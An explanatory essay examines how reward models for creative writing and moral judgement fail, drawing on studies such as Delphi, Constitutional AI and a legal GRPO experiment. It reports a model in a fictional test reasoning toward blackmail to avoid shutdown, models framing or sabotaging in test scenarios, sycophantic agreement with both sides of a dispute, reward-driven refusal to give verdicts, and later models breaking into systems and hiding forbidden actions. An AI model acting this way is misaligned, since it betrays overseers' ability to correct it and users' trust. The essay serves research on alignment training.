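A reward model is trained on works that people have already judged, so it has the least evidence about work unlike any of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. Their scorer was trained only on machine-written paragraphs and edited versions of them, so it couldn't properly reward better human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 by less established writers, each assigned 7.5. The refitted scorer gave a set of passages by award-winning authors a median of 8.9, well above the median for any language model writing from short prompts. This shows that the scorer had generalised, but to the kind of writing that prize juries had already recognised.

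Novelty also depends on what else people have read. A twist that delights readers at first becomes stale after many stories use it, but a fixed reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Optimisation can therefore train a model to keep reusing an idea that was once fresh, because the reward doesn't fall with repetition.

Written criteria don't capture novelty well either. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting which Reddit stories readers would vote for. One used a large set of written criteria and automatic checks, and the other was a model trained directly on the stories. Given one popular and one unpopular story, the criteria ranked the popular one higher 66.5% of the time, and the trained model 79.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria's gain over guessing was 16.5 points,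 or 57% of the trained model's 29.2-point gain.

Some of the trained model's lead came from cues unrelated to quality. As the researchers removed these cues, its figure fell towards 73%, so the lead shrank but did not disappear. They also asked two people to describe what the criteria had missed in texts from several fields. The most common answers were clear writing and a surprising turn. When an answer depended on comparing the text with other work, it was usually novelty.

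A reward model can still learn what current readers find creative. Fein and colleagues trained their scorer on stories from before 2023 and tested it on later ones, so taste on that forum was not changing too fast to learn. Xia and colleagues grouped their test stories by the quality that most distinguished the winner, and their reward model did best, at 78.8%, where that quality was creativity. The difficulty comes when a policy produces large amounts of the writing that readers currently find creative.

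### What expert and lay readers prefer

A developer also has to decide whose taste to reward. The scorer that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits matched only 51.0% of a general crowd's choices between chatbot answers. In the test by Xia and colleagues, the same scorer picked the right story 24.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Language models supplied most of the first votes in that test, so the low figure may partly reflect a difference between expert and machine taste.

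Experts and ordinary readers seem to look for different things. Experts who edit machine prose tend to remove clichés, ornate language and explanations that readers could work out for themselves. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of Reddit stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. Experts' choices may also be easier to put into words. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria matched a trained model at predicting which stories would appear on best-of lists, but not at predicting readers' votes.

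Readers sometimes prefer machine writing when they don't know who wrote it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programmes with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned (trained further) on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine version 62% of the time. The study's 131 lay judges also favoured the fine-tuned models' writing.

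The result varies by author. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers preferred the machine version on quality for 28 of 30 authors. The preference rate ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. For Tony Tulathimutte, readers preferred the machine version 55% of the time on quality but only 18% of the time on how well it imitated his style.

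These experiments measured how well people and models could imitate an established author's style, which is easier to learn from examples than originality. They also used fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce text like the books it is given, so there was no reward model to exploit. Experts chose the models' writing 17.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 62% of the time after, but a model can learn this way only from books that someone has already written.

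## Can ethical judgement be trained against a reward model?

A reward model for ethical judgement could score a verdict, the reasons given for it, or how a model behaves across many situations. Suppose someone asks whether to move their mother into a care home against her wishes. The verdict is yes or no, and the reasons might include her safety and her right to decide for herself. To score behaviour, a developer would have to see whether the model also respects people's wishes in other cases, including when it acts on its own and nobody has asked its opinion.

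Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that they mainly checked whether the models' verdicts matched human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. If the person asking also does the rating, a policy can raise its score by agreeing with them. For example, if the mother's two children disagree and each asks separately, it can tell both that they are right. The GPT-4o update showed how extreme this agreement can become. Developers can detect some of it without knowing the correct verdict by describing the same dispute from each side and checking that the answer stays the same, but this won't catch a verdict that is consistently wrong.

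If the reward also depends on reasons, a policy can learn to write a fluent justification for whatever it was going to conclude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fictional test in which models could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model admits that its plan might count as blackmail, calls the matter an ethical grey area, and goes ahead because its assigned goal is important. A judge that rewarded weighing competing considerations might give this response some credit. The written reasons may also differ from whatever produced the choice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

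A model's conduct is closest to what developers care about, and good scores for its verdicts or reasons are a poor substitute for good conduct. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites research suggesting that models can discuss moral concepts well yet apply them inconsistently when making decisions. But no set of test situations covers everything a model might encounter, and a model can avoid mistakes on any such set by committing to as little as possible.

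### Refusing to commit

Suppose 80% of raters approve of a balanced answer that sets out both sides and leaves the decision to the person asking. On a question that divides raters 60 to 40, the more popular verdict gets only 60% approval, so the reward favours the balanced answer. The policy would learn to give a verdict only when more than 80% of raters agree with it. That might be reasonable restraint about the care home, but the policy would also take no position on any injustice that a quarter of raters would defend.

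A small study in a nearby domain, legal reasoning, shows how completely a model can stop giving verdicts. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used GRPO to train an open model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The table shows results on 320 test questions.

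| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The last accuracy figure is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before. Overall accuracy fell because answers were missing.

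Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under a reward like this, a policy that never gives a verdict scores at least as well as one that gives verdicts in the same style. The formula gives no points for a verdict and penalises short answers. They estimate that a bare correct answer scored about −1.1, while the policy's outputs averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. A bonus for correctness would therefore have to exceed roughly 2 points for a short correct answer to score above that average.

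However, the token limit may have cut off the model's answers, rather than the model having learned to avoid committing itself. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and the outputs grew until they filled the 256-token limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't separate these explanations, and they trained only one model, once. A learned reward model would probably detect a missing answer to a yes-or-no question. Answers to ethical questions would be harder to score, because declining to give a verdict is sometimes the right response.

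### Learning moral judgement from people

The best-known attempt to learn moral verdicts directly from people is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Delphi reads a short description of a situation and returns a judgement such as "it's rude". The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements they combined from four existing datasets. Most of the people who supplied them were educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

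Delphi's judgement of an act could depend on its purpose. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that its answers to unseen examples matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples of the task. Delphi's rate is far above the rates at which people agree about summaries or research reports, probably because many of the situations are everyday ones that divide few people. One of the four datasets consists of deliberately unambiguous cases.

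A scorer like this can be useful under light optimisation. Jiang and colleagues had a small language model propose sentences for short stories and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive ones. Human raters found the resulting stories 12% to 31% better than the strongest alternatives on measures such as care and fairness, with no loss of language quality.

Delphi's mistakes became obvious once the public could question it. Visitors sent more than four million queries, and within days people were circulating answers that were racist, sexist or favourable to genocide, according to the Carnegie Council. Delphi also called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. It did especially badly on queries that attached a benefit to an atrocity, such as committing genocide if it creates jobs. It called eating with the left hand in India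 normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues measured one kind of bias by asking Delphi about 8,094 statements that a certain group has a certain human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, and about 6% of those about economic status. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have rejected some of the original statements as descriptions of how people are treated, which it could not reliably distinguish from judgements of how they ought to be treated.

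They then took 78,131 of the public's queries, had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers, and retrained the model. Rejections of the original statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is renewal on a small scale, with the public searching for errors as a policy would during training.

For a single question, Delphi is closer to a vote than to the mere averaging of opinions that critics object to. If 60% of annotators would call an action wrong and 40% would call it okay, a model trained to predict their answers will most often output "wrong", without showing that a minority disagreed or who was asked.

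*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, questions whether the data concern morality. Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. Whether you should do your homework can depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve or what the rules require, and only the last makes it an ethical question. The reply also doubts that anyone could define a representative sample of moral situations. Jiang and colleagues included social rules on purpose, citing psychologists who find no clear line between social and moral rules. That is a fair defence of Delphi as a description of people's attitudes, but it is less help to a developer who needs a reward model to treat rudeness and cruelty as different kinds of wrong.

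### When people prefer the machine's advice

Newer models give moral advice that many people rate above an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

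In an earlier study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, American adults read ten pairs of moral evaluations, one by GPT-4 and one by a university student, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue and intelligence. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, people identified it more often than chance. In the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, the researchers suggest that people may have identified GPT-4's evaluations because they seemed better.

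These ratings are good evidence that people like the advice, but much weaker evidence that it is sound. Raters judge only the text, and clear, warm, confident prose can make a bad argument look good. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style. Raters may also call advice "morally correct" because it matches what they already thought.

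To separate persuasiveness from soundness, researchers could have the same model argue for the opposite verdict on each dilemma, in the same style, and show that version to other raters. If both versions scored equally well, the ratings would be almost no evidence of which verdict was right. In the experiments on reading questions and programs, researchers could use an answer key to find that training had made models more convincing without making them more accurate. Training on ratings of moral advice could have the same effect, but there would be no answer key to detect it with. The British Psychological Society's account of the Aharoni study raises a related worry that people who think highly of a machine's moral reasoning may accept harmful guidance from it.

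### Written principles

Developers can instead write down how a model should behave and train it to follow the document. Anthropic introduced a version of this, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers using short written principles, and developers trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, a language model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and developers trained a reward model on those choices. People no longer had to judge whether each answer was harmless, but developers still trained the model against a reward model.

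The documents have since become longer and more explanatory. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude sets out how the model should act and why, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec with a similar purpose. A written standard has clear advantages over ratings because people can read, debate and change it, and because it can require behaviour that raters tend to mark down, such as unwelcome honesty.

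Someone still has to decide whether an answer follows the document. When principles such as honesty and kindness conflict, a judge must weigh them in each case, and a policy can exploit the judge's habits in doing so. Abstention also remains difficult to judge with written principles. According to one of Anthropic's prompts for generating training documents, refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice. Yet in a training example that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random to publish, a security architect for a power grid asks how much capacity an automated defence should be able to cut off without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, because it doesn't know the grid and others should share the decision, then suggests a tiered system and several questions to investigate. Many readers would call that good judgement, but a scorer would have to distinguish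 it from an answer that used the same words to dodge the question.

### What carries over to new situations

Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training change how a model behaves in situations it hasn't seen. They used fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. The untrained baseline took the bad option 22% of the time.

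They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. They produced a second set the same way, but added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, then removed those instructions before training. In a third dataset, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Bad option taken |
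|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a broader range of conduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues think that the similar scenarios suppressed the tested behaviour without changing its cause. When all the examples contain the same sort of planted temptation, a narrow lesson, such as "don't take the bait in stories like this", fits them as well as a general one. The narrow lesson fits advice about copyright disputes and power grids less well.

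The content of the answers mattered far more than the change to an advice format. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. When trained on data made without that step, the model took the bad option 19% of the time, barely less often than with no training.

Training on generated articles about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. It cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

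The researchers also tried choosing training transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic was then using in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This worked even less well than having a language model check that Claude had resisted the temptation. They believe the preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these settings because it dated from a period when most safety training consisted of ordinary chat. A preference model trained on approval of conversations was thus a poor guide to conduct when a model acted by itself, even before any policy had learned to exploit it.

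These results are encouraging for teaching reasons, but they have two limits. Blackmail and framing people for crimes are clear wrongs, so success in avoiding them is weak evidence of good judgement on questions that divide thoughtful people. Most of the experiments also trained models to imitate good examples instead of maximising a score. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encouraged it, and that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

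Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment in a statement of research priorities, so it doesn't overturn the measured results. But it draws on experience with later models, some of which had broken into real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Taken together, the measured results and Lindsey's assessment most likely mean that some training generalizes much better than other training, and that developers can't yet count on training to generalize.

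### If moral truth doesn't depend on approval

Better data and broader training would make a reward model better at predicting what people approve of. Whether people's approval is the right target depends on what moral claims are about, a question that philosophers dispute in metaethics.

Moral realists in the strict sense hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a reward model fitted to approval can be wrong on every question. Suppose that raters are mistaken about 10% of yes-or-no moral questions, and a reward model matches them on 95%. Its real accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the raters are right when it disagrees with them. A reward model that matched them perfectly would be right 90% of the time. The developer would measure the two models' accuracy as 95% and 100%, because the test labels come from people with the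 same mistaken views.

This differs from the story writer's overuse of "galactic", which any reader could notice. In a society that accepted slavery, a reward model that approved of it would pass every test that the society's typical raters could set. The reward model would be wrong before any optimisation against it, so stopping early wouldn't help.

Realists can still give approval some weight. Most think that careful moral judgement is some evidence of moral truth, much as careful observation is evidence about the physical world. Opponents of slavery often argued from things their audience already believed, such as that cruelty is wrong, and from the testimony of enslaved people. If some of people's judgements can be used to correct errors in others, a developer could learn from them, but only by treating some as better evidence than others.

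A relativist might say instead that "wrong" means whatever a particular community condemns. Building a reward model would then involve only the familiar problems of measuring opinion and choosing the community. But this view implies that slavery would not be wrong if our own community condoned it, and few people accept that.

### If it depends on what people would endorse on reflection

Other philosophers hold that an act is wrong if people would condemn it after considering the facts, the arguments and the position of everyone affected, whether or not they condemn it now. This gives developers a target connected to real people, but no dataset records the judgements people would make under those conditions. Raters usually spend a few minutes on an answer and haven't heard the best objections to their view. Developers could get a better approximation by giving raters more time and a chance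 to argue, as the researchers in *TASTE* had.

The standard account of such reflection comes from John Rawls. As Jiang and colleagues explain, he proposed in 1951 that philosophers should look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. By 1971 he thought that ethics must "work from both ends". When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we sometimes give up the judgement, and sometimes revise the principle because we can't give the judgement up. The aim is *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which our principles and judgements fit together.

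Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but sees nothing wrong with claiming to love a disappointing present from a friend. They might limit the principle to lies that do harm, or decide to be more honest about presents. Either way, they would now grade answers by a different standard. A reward model fitted to their earlier judgements would give a lower score to the answer that persuaded them to change their mind.

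Jiang and colleagues built a partial version of this process, called Delphi-Hybrid. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgements of them, adds verdicts from ten fixed moral rules, and discards the judgements whose removal best resolves the contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's positive judgement of achieving a greater good conflicts with its negative judgement of genocide and with the rule against killing. The system resolves the conflict with a negative verdict.

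The hybrid's accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries that people had used to trip Delphi up, and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The drop may reflect ordinary mistakes, but moral corrections would also lower the score, because any departure from the original labels counts as an error. The system can also use its rules to overturn a judgement about a case, but has no way to revise a rule in response to one.

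A fixed score could represent the end point of reflective equilibrium if everyone who reflected long enough would arrive at the same one. The obstacle would then be practical, because nobody has got there and recorded the results. If people could reach different equilibria depending on where they started or which arguments they heard first, a single score would have to favour some of them arbitrarily, though several scores could represent the range. If reflection has no end, because new situations keep raising new questions, any fixed score would represent a standard that people will later want to change.

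Developers could refit the reward model as people's views develop. They would then need to tell whether people changed their minds because of good reasons or skilful persuasion. That is harder when the people supplying the new judgements have been taking moral advice from the policy.
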